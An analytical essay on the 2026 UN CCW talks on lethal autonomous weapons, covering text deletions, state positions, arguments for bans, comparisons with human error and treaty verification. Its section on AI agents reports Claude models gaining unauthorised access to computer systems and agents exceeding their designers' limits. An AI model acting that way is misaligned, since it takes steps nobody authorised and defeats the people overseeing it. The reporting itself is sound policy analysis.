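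The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock so that the session would formally finish on time. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Statements at the following week's preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, largely confirm the removals. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

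| Subject | December 2025 draft | Drafts of June to September 2026 | Adopted report, as delegations and Human Rights Watch describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects that nobody can anticipate | Bans use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires | Ban kept in the July draft | No such ban, according to Brazil and the ICRC |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | None of these words; states should ensure that people understand the weapon's limits and anticipated effects | Required | Removed; the weapon's use and anticipated effects must be understandable |
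| Modified weapons | Review of changes that significantly affect targeting or anticipated effects | Review kept | Removed, according to Ireland |
| Changes to the weapon's own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Kept, with "material" changes as the standard | Human authorisation not included, according to Norway |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September | Not included |
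| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | Kept | Removed |

Brazil told the preparatory meeting that all earlier versions of the rolling text had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability. The December version does not mention them, so the words were added or restored in 2026 and lasted only a few months. The removal of the ban matters more, because the ban had been in the December text and had provisional consensus.

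The remaining requirement on understanding is also weaker than it was in December. States were then supposed to ensure that the responsible people understood the weapon's capabilities and limits. On 3 September, In den Bosch changed this to require only that those people be able to understand them, because actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. An army could meet the new requirement by providing a clear manual, even if nobody read it.

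The objection to the deleted terms has some merit, because explainability has no settled meaning for neural networks, and a rule requiring it without a definition might ban nothing or everything. But IHL already relies on words such as "feasible" and "excessive" that no formula defines. Predictability is easier to specify than explainability, for instance as a maximum error rate that tests must support for each approved set of conditions. In one draft, the chair had extended the requirement to cover the weapon's effects as well as its operation, according to a United Nations transcript. The states that objected could have asked for the terms to be defined instead of deleted.

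Human Rights Watch also says that the final report narrows the scope from all international law to IHL alone. Brazil and in den Bosch described the wording as international law applicable in armed conflict. That is still narrower than all international law, but it arguably leaves room for human rights law where it applies in war.

The report does make progress on the definition. States agreed for the first time on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon, based on what a system can do rather than its intended purpose. The description excludes weapons that attack only a "specific group of targets". The US directive leaves a similar phrase unclear, but in den Bosch put an interpretation on record before states adopted the report without a vote, according to the United Nations transcript. He said a specific group is one that people have picked out themselves, such as a particular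 formation. If people choose only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the software decides which objects to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous, so the description would cover the tank-hunting drone.

The deletions do not change existing law. An army still violates Article 51 if it uses a weapon whose effects it cannot limit. But without the deleted wording, states have not agreed on what Article 51 requires of a learned recogniser, so each will decide for itself how much evidence of predictability is enough.

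### The reasons four states give

The United States argues that the group should explain existing rules in detail and not invent new concepts. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, by the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, describes an earlier session where the US delegation warned that the alternative was "a subjective approach" that would vary with each state's policies. Austria answered that control was already implicit in Article 57 and that new technology justified a new concept.

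On 3 September the US delegation called its remaining concerns technical. It wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and mark anything that was not a legal principle. The ban on effects that people cannot anticipate may not have met this standard, since Article 51 refers to effects that people cannot limit and uses "anticipated" only for the military advantage of an attack. A week later, according to the United Nations transcript, the United States asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. It also proposed expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These suggestions are useful, but voluntary exchanges are a weak substitute for an obligation to review weapons.

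Russia told the same meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it had seen no convincing argument for further restrictions. It regards human control as important but wants each state to choose its form. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the kind of harm that IHL is meant to prevent. That may be true for some weapons and targets, but Russia offered no figures, and its own autonomous drone has probably been used against a petrol station in a city.

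Israel praised the CCW as the right forum and stressed that the report does not prejudge whether any future instrument will be binding. It was willing to continue the discussions under whatever mandate the parties agreed on.

Türkiye gave the most detailed reservations on the last evening, in a statement recorded in full in the United Nations transcript. It accepted the report only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as referring to duties each state already has, which matters because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also denied that accepting the wording made these duties customary law. In its view, human control and judgement are not new legal standards and do not require constant direct control of the weapon.

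Türkiye also insisted that the report should not lead to a binding treaty, hinder legitimate research and industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data. A state can have good commercial and military reasons to keep training data secret, and it can still review its weapons internally. But secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether a recogniser's training data included snow, harvesters or the vehicles of a particular town.

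Other states had different reasons for caution. India wanted to avoid stigmatising new technology. Singapore also hoped for binding rules but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that develop and use these weapons.

### The October vote and the November conference

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, and 70 of them were CCW parties, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 are about 55 per cent of the CCW's 128 parties, enough to win a majority vote but not to meet a consensus rule.

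The UN General Assembly can vote, but its resolutions do not bind states. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution that the ICRC described as a call by 163 of the UN's 193 members to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews. That is more than twice the number Human Rights Watch had counted a month earlier, which suggests that some governments would support a resolution without committing to a binding treaty in Geneva.

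The CCW review conference met from 16 to 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Campaigners wanted the expert group to have a one-year mandate, but the parties gave it two years to produce an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

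The parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The article relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu, speaking in English, said "elaborate". "Develop" and "elaborate" are probably translations of the same word, because RTS broadcasts in French and *élaborer* can mean either.

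The 2021 mandate also contained the word "elaborate", but the group then had to produce possible measures. In 2023 it had to produce elements of an instrument, and now it must produce the instrument itself. Anews reports that Nakamitsu called this a significant achievement and said the path to binding rules was still open. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity.

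The conference president expects the next two years to clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. The experts can return to the deleted wording on predictability, because the September report was expressly without prejudice to later discussions. If they recommend a binding protocol in 2028, the parties will need consensus to adopt it, and it will bind only the states that join.

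## What are the arguments for a prohibition, and what would each prohibit?

The CCW experts have two years to produce an instrument, and they must decide which weapons, if any, it should prohibit. The main organisations calling for a treaty want to prohibit only some autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), written to persuade governments, states that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons". Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly ask for a protocol that prohibits some and regulates others.

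Five arguments recur in the debate. Each combines a principle with a claim about the weapons.

| Argument | Principle | Claim about the weapons | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable effects | People may use a weapon only if they can limit its effects | Some weapons have effects that nobody can foresee, and so nobody can limit them | States should ban those weapons |
| Burden of proof | An army must show that a weapon is reliable before using it | Tests cannot show this for conditions that nobody has sampled | States should ban the weapon until the army has shown it |
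| Shared faults | Nobody should risk a huge number of wrongful strikes at once, even if the chance is small | Copies of a recogniser can fail together faster than people can stop them | States should ban large fleets of such weapons |
| Blame | People may use a weapon only if someone can fairly be blamed for the wrongful deaths it causes | Some errors of learned weapons are nobody's fault | States should ban those weapons |
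| Targeting people | Only a person may decide to kill a person | Some autonomous weapons leave that decision to software | States should ban those weapons, however accurate they are |

Better technology could weaken the arguments about unforeseeable effects, proof and shared faults, because they depend on how well people can predict, test and stop today's weapons. It would not affect the objection to targeting people, which would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. It could only partly weaken the argument about blame, because a better weapon would cause fewer wrongful deaths, but a larger share of them might be nobody's fault.

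### Effects that nobody can foresee

The ICRC argues that users can limit a weapon's effects only if they can predict them "with a reasonable degree of certainty". Users therefore need to know how its sensors work, what its target profile is, and how it might behave or malfunction where they use it. In the ICRC's view, sending a weapon after military vehicles without knowing what else could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC expects weapons that use machine learning to often fail this requirement.

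One can object that people can limit a weapon's effects without predicting what its recogniser will do. Suppose a drone has one small warhead, flies for ten minutes and cannot leave a square kilometre of desert that contains only enemy troops. Its user doesn't know which objects the recogniser will label as tanks, but does know that the drone will strike at most once and that no civilians will be nearby.

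The ICRC could reply that the law also requires users to direct a weapon at a military objective, and that drawing a boundary around an area does not do that. This reply is weak in the desert, where almost anything the drone could hit belongs to the enemy, but much stronger over a town, where a square kilometre may contain hundreds of civilian vehicles.

The argument therefore supports a ban on using a weapon when its user does not know how often it errs and does not know that civilians are absent. It is a weaker case for banning the weapon's manufacture, unless the user would know neither of these things in any realistic use. It also applies to some weapons without machine learning, such as one that follows simple rules the manufacturer has kept secret from the army.

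### Reliability that nobody has shown

Image recognition algorithms are "brittle" and can fail unpredictably in the real world, according to a 2022 workshop report from the Council of Delegates, a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. The radar benchmarks, in which accuracy fell sharply in new scenes, support this description. Critics conclude that an army should have to prove that a weapon is reliable before using it.

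The burden of proof matters because the evidence is often thin. If a drone has been tested 300 times without a mistake, a critic can say that nobody has shown its error rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the manufacturer can answer that nobody has shown it is higher. Both are right, so the decision depends on which of them has to provide the missing evidence.

Engineers who understand how a weapon works can often extend their test results to new conditions. A shell fired in an unfamiliar valley obeys the same laws of motion, and gunners can correct for wind and air temperature. Engineers have no comparable theory for predicting what a network will do with images of an unfamiliar town. The argument depends on this difference, because a rule that simply required testing in all the conditions of the next war would also ban every rifle, guided missile and soldier, none of which has been tested that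 way.

It is therefore reasonable to require more evidence for learned weapons, though not proof for every possible condition. An army could meet the requirement by showing that a weapon achieves a stated error rate under a stated range of operating conditions. The resulting ban would cover every learned weapon outside its tested conditions and would end for each weapon once the army produced the evidence.

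Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument about his own industry's products in February 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" today, and that such weapons also need oversight and safeguards that do not yet exist. He said that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American soldiers and civilians, and that the Pentagon had not accepted its offer to work together on making the systems more reliable.

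Amodei did not call for a permanent ban. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, and he supported the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine. He made the statement during a contract dispute in which the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused him of wanting personal control of the US military, which has no bearing on whether the models are reliable.

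Amodei's warning deserves some weight because his company risked losing a customer by admitting that its product was unsuitable. But he gave no error rates, and newer models may perform differently. His warning is also only indirect evidence about the small detectors that fit on a drone's chip, because "frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models.

### Faults that many weapons share

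Scharre gives the fullest version of the argument from shared faults in his account of how copies of a weapon fail together, but he uses it to defend human involvement in attacks, not to argue for a treaty ban. The obvious objection is that a shared fault need not increase the average number of mistakes. In the example of 1,000 munitions, the expected number of wrongful strikes was 10 whether the faults were shared or separate. If only that number matters, a shared fault is no worse than many separate ones.

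Defenders of the argument can reply that harm may grow faster than the number of strikes. A town that loses one of its ten ambulances can still take most of the wounded to hospital, but a town that loses all ten cannot. Suppose, purely for illustration, that harm increases with the square of the number of wrongful strikes, N. The average harm is then

E[N²] = (E[N])² + Var(N)

Var(N), the variance, measures how widely the number of strikes varies around its average. With independent errors, the average harm is 100 + 9.9, or about 110. If all the munitions fail together, there is a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 strikes, so the average harm is 0.01 × 1,000², or 10,000. That is about 91 times as much, for the same expected number of strikes.

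This difference disappears if harm is proportional to the number of strikes. The reply is most convincing where many simultaneous mistakes could overwhelm hospitals, or where another state could take them for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

Even then, the argument supports a limit on numbers better than a ban. If an army may launch only ten copies of a one-way drone before it checks the results, a shared fault can cause at most ten wrongful strikes. The ICRC proposes a similar limit on how many strikes an autonomous weapon may carry out. Such a limit should also apply to weapons with programmed rules, since their copies can share a fault too. It would not stop an army from using a single, very unreliable drone.

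### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Sparrow's argument depends on the principle that soldiers can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He compared learning weapons to child soldiers, who act partly on their own but cannot fairly be held fully responsible. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the CCW experts in March, argues more broadly that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

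If an autonomous drone hits an ambulance because of an error nobody could have foreseen, the deaths resemble those caused when a tyre bursts on a carefully maintained army lorry. Nobody proposes banning lorries over such accidents, so it is unclear why deaths that are nobody's fault should be a reason to ban autonomous drones.

The best reply is that autonomous weapons can weaken the incentive to take care. Gunners have a reason to check their targets because they can be punished for firing carelessly. Punishment cannot deter software, and if nobody is at fault for its errors, the people who build and use it have less reason to prevent them.

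Crootof proposes a rule along these lines: states would pay compensation even for blameless errors. Such a rule would restore much of that incentive. If states accepted it, the argument from blame would be a weak basis for a ban, but the argument is stronger while they refuse.

The two versions of the argument also cover different weapons. Sparrow was mainly concerned with future machines that learn from experience and make choices their designers could not predict. A drone that looks for tanks using fixed constants is much simpler, so his argument applies to it only partly. The argument from Stop Killer Robots could cover any autonomous weapon, including one without a neural network, if people lack meaningful control over it. How many weapons that includes depends on how a treaty defines "meaningful".

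### Machines that select people

In their 2023 *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross" and asked states to agree on new rules by 2026. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, told the news agency AFP during the November 2026 conference that autonomous weapons that target people reduce them to sensor data, so that a machine process determines who lives and who dies (Boursorama, *Robots tueurs*, 2026).

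But war has rarely met this standard. An artillery crew that shells a trench at night does not see the soldiers in it or consider any of them individually. The harm to a soldier who is killed is the same whether a gunner or a program chose the target. A drone that attacks only tanks also kills the people inside them.

An artillery crew chooses to fire on a particular trench at a particular moment and can be asked why, but nobody chooses the people a drone attacks when it searches a wide area for them. A ban on weapons that target people would not save everyone, since tank crews could still be attacked, but the line is workable. States drew a similar one in the 1997 landmine treaty, which bans mines that a person sets off but allows mines designed for vehicles.

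This reply is convincing for a drone that searches a whole district. It is weaker where a commander has established that a small area contains only enemy soldiers, because sending a drone there resembles the decision to shell the trench. People who disagree about that case disagree about values, so measuring the drone's error rate would not settle their disagreement.

The ICRC also has practical reasons for banning these weapons, some of which depend on failure. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may look like one who is about to shoulder the rifle and fire. Better recognition could make that mistake rarer. In another of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects the thief from attack if the motive is personal gain, but not if the theft is meant to help the enemy. A better camera would not reveal the motive, and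 a human guard might not know it either, but the guard could shout a warning or make an arrest.

Gisel also warns that terrorists, criminal groups and repressive governments would use such weapons. That danger increases with accuracy, because a drone that reliably finds people is more useful to a murderer than one that often crashes.

The ban the ICRC proposed in August 2026 covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way. It would prohibit a simple gun that fires at body heat, whether or not it used machine learning, but would allow a learned weapon that targets vehicles.

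### Does evidence about AI agents apply to recognisers?

Gisel also compared unpredictable weapons with recent failures of other AI systems. HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, a machine-assisted summary of the AFP interview, reports that he said autonomous AI software had repeatedly gone far beyond the limits its designers had set. He asked people to imagine the risk of building such "unpredictable agents" into a weapon. Anthropic reported such failures on 30 July 2026, when it said that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

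An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works out how to reach a given goal and carries out the steps by running commands or operating other software. It can exceed its limits by taking a step that nobody authorised, such as entering a computer outside the test. The recogniser in the imaginary tank-hunting drone cannot take such steps, such as enlarging the permitted search area or adding buses to the target list, because it only labels and scores what the camera shows. It can label a harvester as a tank, but we cannot estimate how often that will happen from an agent's break-in.

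Agents are also less predictable because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an agent may do different things when given the same task twice. A recogniser with fixed constants ordinarily has no such randomness. The ICRC's warning to governments that "non-deterministic AI" increases unpredictability "exponentially" therefore fits agents better than recognisers, though the ICRC gives no figures.

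The comparison supports a general lesson, since both kinds of system get their behaviour from training and can fail in ways their developers did not expect. But tests of recognisers, such as the radar benchmarks, provide much better evidence about recognisers.

Agent failures would become directly relevant if armies let agents plan missions, write target profiles or coordinate swarms. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that American national security agencies were already using Claude for work including operational planning. An agent that widened a drone's search area to complete its mission would create a danger that no test of the recogniser could reveal.

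### Five bans applied to one drone

The differences between the proposed bans are clearest when they are all applied to the same weapon. Suppose an army trains a one-way drone to find fuel tanks. The Insider reports that the drone in Zaporizhzhia was similarly trained to recognise propane tanks. The army's drone has no radio, and its constants stay fixed after launch. Its developers have tested it thoroughly on military fuel depots in open country, but never in towns. The army could send it to such a depot or to a petrol station in a town.

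| What the treaty bans | Depot in open country | Petrol station in a town | Effect on other weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All autonomous weapons | Banned | Banned | Also bans automatic missile defences on warships |
| Weapons that target people | Allowed | Allowed | Bans even simple guns triggered by body heat |
| Weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Probably allowed | Probably banned | Depends on the meaning of "sufficiently" |
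| Weapons that use machine learning at all | Banned | Banned | Allows cruder weapons that follow programmed rules |
| Weapons that learn after activation | Allowed | Allowed | Affects few weapons known to be in use |

"Allowed" means only that the ban in question would not prohibit the attack. Existing law would still protect the people at the petrol station, and the station itself unless it had become a military objective.

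A ban on all autonomous weapons would be the easiest to describe, but it would remove defences that protect ships while endangering few civilians. The appeal that Guterres and Spoljaric renewed in August 2026 "stops short of calling for a blanket ban", according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

The broad position on machine learning comes from the 2023 appeal by Guterres and Spoljaric, in which they described machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself" and called its control of autonomous weapons unacceptably dangerous. The phrase "writes itself" is misleading for most recognisers, because their constants normally stay fixed during a mission.

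Banning machine learning could also make some weapons worse. A manufacturer could replace the fuel-tank recogniser with a programmed rule, such as diving at any large cylinder that is warmer than its surroundings. The new drone would be legal but might attack far more boilers and water tanks. The renewed appeal by Guterres and Spoljaric does not mention machine learning. The ICRC currently holds that weapons with machine learning are likely to have unpredictable effects, a position that leaves room for exceptions and is easier to defend.

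A ban on learning after activation would avoid that problem but change little. It would not cover the fuel-tank drone, and developers could still retrain the network between missions and load new constants before the next launch. The ban would still be worth having as a precaution, because a weapon that rewrites its own constants could make its test results out of date during an attack.

The ICRC's wording on unpredictable effects comes closest to the problem with learned weapons, because it allows the depot and the petrol station to be treated differently. For individual attacks, the ICRC wants users to understand the weapon well enough to be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. But states could read the word "explained" in very different ways. The ban would cover nearly all learned weapons if the word means giving the reasons for each of a network's answers,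 but almost none if a manual and a short training course are enough.

If the drone was looking for propane tanks, a ban on weapons that target people would not have protected the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia. The ICRC's proposed restrictions would have protected them better. For weapons that remain legal, the ICRC wants to limit targets to military objectives by nature, such as battle tanks, military radars and warships, and to limit use to places where civilians are absent. A fuel tank can look the same at an army base and on a farm, so even a system that recognised fuel tanks perfectly could not establish that its target was military.

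The restriction on types of target appeared in earlier drafts of the CCW text but was gone by July 2026. In August, the ICRC asked states to put it back. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) records that when the ICRC first recommended its rules, it told the CCW experts that the rules were in line with what armies already did. That made them relatively easy to accept. But if Russia now sends autonomous drones to attack petrol stations, as the evidence from Zaporizhzhia suggests, the same rules would require it to give up a weapon it is using.

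## Would a ban cost lives, or fail to hold?

A ban could do harm by taking away weapons that make fewer mistakes than the soldiers they replace, or by leaving armies that obey the ban weaker than those that don't. The first objection is partly a question of fact, which careful tests could do much to answer.

### People misidentify targets too

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. Some reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing.

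The roboticist Ronald Arkin had errors like this in mind when he argued for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He wrote that a robot feels no fear or anger and need not shoot first to save itself. It could also avoid people's habit of fitting new information to their expectations. Arkin claimed only that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect. In 2013 he said he preferred a moratorium to a ban, because a ban could end research that might save civilians.

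Plenty of evidence shows that soldiers behave badly under strain. The US Army surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. About a tenth admitted hitting or kicking a civilian or damaging property unnecessarily, and soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. In a Norwegian experiment that Rolf Larsen published in 2001, military cadets who had hardly slept for days received orders to fire at what should have been dummies. Real people had taken the dummies' places, and the instructors had secretly made the weapons harmless. More than half of the cadets pulled the trigger. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 Americans, about a quarter of all US battle deaths.

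Rested people with time to look also make mistakes. On 29 August 2021 an American drone team followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours and then destroyed it, mistaking an aid worker for a bomber. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication.

These cases show that human error is common and sometimes terrible, but we cannot use them to calculate a false-positive rate to compare with a machine's. They give us counts of victims, or of admissions in a survey, but nobody recorded how often soldiers saw a civilian and correctly held their fire.

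Revenge differs from misidentification, since a soldier who shoots a prisoner in revenge has usually recognised him correctly. A drone would not take revenge on its own, but it would carry out a vengeful commander's order, which a soldier can refuse.

The United States made a broader case to the CCW experts in a 2018 working paper on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies. The benefits it listed were weapons that destroy or deactivate themselves, better knowledge of where civilians are, better estimates of a strike's effects, automatic selection and engagement of targets, and less need to return fire immediately. Only automatic selection requires software to choose the target, so an army can have the other benefits while people keep that choice. The ICRC itself wants self-destruction or self-neutralisation for any autonomous weapon that nobody can supervise.

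Kramer reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an ordinary shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit. A weapon with mediocre image recognition may indeed be safer than a shell fired into a village. But the same camera and network could be used only to veto strikes. A gunner would pick the target, and the software could cancel the strike if, for instance, it detected a bus. Such a munition could not select a harvester as its target after mistaking it for a tank. Commanders who trusted the veto might fire more freely, so the gain in safety is not certain. Still, a treaty on autonomous weapons need not prohibit these munitions, because a person chooses the target.

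### What would a fair comparison look like?

A test of Arkin's claim would have to give soldiers and the weapon the same task, such as looking for tanks among the same vehicles, in the same weather and with a realistic share of civilian traffic. Each would have the information available in battle. Testers would count wrongful attacks separately from missed targets, and they would have to include conditions missing from the network's training data.

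Even then, a single average would not be enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign consists of 1,000 attacks and that 3% of campaigns take place in conditions unlike those in the network's training data.

| Wrongful strikes per campaign | Human crews | Learned weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions (97 campaigns in 100) | 20 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar conditions (3 in 100) | 40 | 300 |
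| Average over all campaigns | 20.6 | 13.9 |

The weapon makes a third fewer wrongful strikes on average, but in the rare bad campaign it makes 300 where people would have made 40. If s is the share of campaigns in unfamiliar conditions, the two averages are equal when

5(1 − s) + 300s = 20(1 − s) + 40s

which gives s ≈ 5.5 per cent. Above that share, people do better on average as well. A trial held only on a familiar range would show the weapon to be four times as good as the crews.

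The number of wrongful strikes also depends on how many attacks the army launches. If the weapon halves the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, but the army launches 3,000 attacks instead of 1,000 because the drones are cheap and need no pilots, wrongful strikes rise from 20 to 30.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for a learned autonomous weapon. The Project Maven figures on recognising tanks come closest, but they leave out false alarms. Manufacturers' claims are no substitute. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose firm The Fourth Law sells drone guidance, claims in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that an autonomous system can spot a target sooner than a person and be more agile. That may well be true, but it is little evidence that the system can tell an army lorry from a civilian one.

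DevDroid, another Ukrainian firm in the same report, is more cautious. It makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but does not offer automatic firing. Its representative fears that the software could not tell Ukrainian soldiers from Russians, who may be wearing the same uniform. Rob Lee, an American military analyst cited in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), likewise says that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, though neither he nor DevDroid's representative gives an error rate.

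Comparing an autonomous weapon with a soldier working alone may be misleading, because an army that has good recognition software can give it to the soldier. Americans for Responsible Innovation regards Maven as the clearest case of such software reducing analysts' errors in a supporting role. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that such teams work. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* he calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", since operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software. If he is right, a ban on autonomous weapons would keep a human reviewer but save few lives. The experiments on automation bias partly support him, but even a poor reviewer may eventually catch an error that every copy of a weapon repeats.

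### Jamming, speed and Ukraine's reasons

Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible. "That is how we preserve the lives of our soldiers," he says in an interview with Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*. He had said earlier, in a New York Times article excerpted in the AI Incident Database, that Ukraine must quickly field AI drones in large numbers or risk defeat. Autonomy could also help a smaller army because, as UNIAN explains, one person may be able to run several drones at once if each operator has fewer decisions to make. Drones that need no pilot would also avoid exposing pilots, who have become prime targets.

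Radio links also fail when operators need them most. Russian jamming is the main cause, but steep dives can also cut the link to the Hornet, a strike drone that Ukrainian operators control through Starlink, because its antenna can lose the satellite.

These are strong reasons for some autonomy, but much of the benefit doesn't require software to choose the target. Once a pilot has marked a vehicle, a lock-on function can finish the attack despite jamming. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam, though the cable limits its range and can snag. Fedorov credits drones with about 95 per cent of Russian casualties along the front. When he gave that figure, the Ukrainian drone that picks its own targets without a radio link was only being tested in strikes on Crimea, so piloted and pre-programmed drones must have caused nearly all of those casualties.

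Autonomous selection may also save less labour than promised. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that drones with machine learning still generally needed people to identify targets or to retrain the model for new environments. A ban could, however, deprive Ukraine of the ability to hunt mobile targets, such as missile launchers, far behind the front, where no link to an operator survives. That would be a real loss, and nobody has published an estimate of its size.

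Defence against missiles leaves a person even less time to act. If a ship's gun opens fire at 2 km, a missile flying at 300 metres per second arrives in less than seven seconds, and one at 900 metres per second in just over two. Drones such as the propeller-driven Shahed are slower, at about 50 metres per second, so an operator who sees one at 10 km has more than three minutes. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* describes an interceptor that automates 95 per cent of the process but still leaves an operator to select the target and order the attack. This arrangement could fail if dozens of drones arrive together, because each needs someone's attention.

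The main proposals would prohibit only weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. Most of the uses that matter to Ukraine would still be allowed.

| Use | Who picks the target? | Ban on targeting people | Ban on unpredictable weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that locks on to a vehicle marked by its pilot | Pilot | Not covered | Not covered |
| Interceptor tested in Kharkiv region | Operator | Not covered | Not covered |
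| Ship's automatic gun against missiles | Software | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Drone tested against depots and equipment in Crimea | Software | Allowed | Depends on the evidence from tests |
| Machine-gun turret that fires at people by itself | Software | Banned | Depends on the evidence from tests |

The automatic turret is an exception. Fedorov believes that sensors, drones and machine guns on automatic turrets can replace most front-line infantry. A turret that guards a trench is defensive in the ordinary sense, and if the ban forces an army to put a soldier there instead, that soldier may die. Supporters of the ban can answer that a remotely controlled turret also keeps its gunner out of the trench. That answer works as long as the gunner stays connected to the turret, and a cable to a fixed turret is easier to protect than a radio signal.

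The ICRC's further restrictions include limiting autonomous weapons to places without civilians. Read literally, this would forbid an interceptor that picks out Shahed drones by itself above Kyiv, a problem the ICRC's supporters seldom discuss. Falling debris can kill people underneath, but they would probably still be safer with the interceptor than without it, because a Shahed that gets through can kill them too. A treaty would need an exception for defences against incoming missiles and drones, with limits on where they may fire.

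Hoskins argues from survival: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." This may be right as a prediction, but it is too broad as a justification, because it would justify poison gas as readily as autonomous drones. Ukraine, which is fighting such a war, has not accepted the argument either, at least officially. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules still require a person to verify targets in the final stage of an attack.

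### Could inspectors tell?

Whether a drone chooses its own targets depends on its software. Two drones with the same camera, computer and warhead may differ only in a setting, which the owner can change after inspectors leave. "We can enable it," a DevDroid representative says of automatic firing. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the ten quadcopters that reportedly killed Russian soldiers had been switched to a "Terminator mode". Their manufacturer disclosed the test about two years later, and Ukraine has not confirmed it.

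Hardware controls would not help much. The Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is not sold in Russia but is available through resellers, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), and the same module has many civilian uses.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For every attack, the army would record what the operator saw and did. It would keep the record secret but give an international body the record's hash, a short code computed from the file. In practice, nobody can construct a different file with the same code. If a strike later came under suspicion, the army would hand over the record, and investigators would compute the hash again to check that nobody had altered the file.

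A matching hash proves only that the record has not changed since the army sealed it. Software could have generated the approval, and the log would still show one. Investigators might still notice approvals that came too fast for a person, or find a strike with no record at all. If a drone had no link to its base, its log could contain only the launch order, and the lack of any later human input would be evidence of a violation if the treaty required supervision.

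States could also declare in advance what each type of weapon may attack, where and for how long, and let inspectors examine samples.

| Check | What it could detect | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed logs | Records altered after a strike; strikes without a record | Automate the approval, or deny having launched the drone |
| Declared limits | Attacks on the wrong kind of object, or outside the area or period | Declare very broad limits |
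| Inspection of hardware | A missing radio or self-destruct device | Change the parts later |
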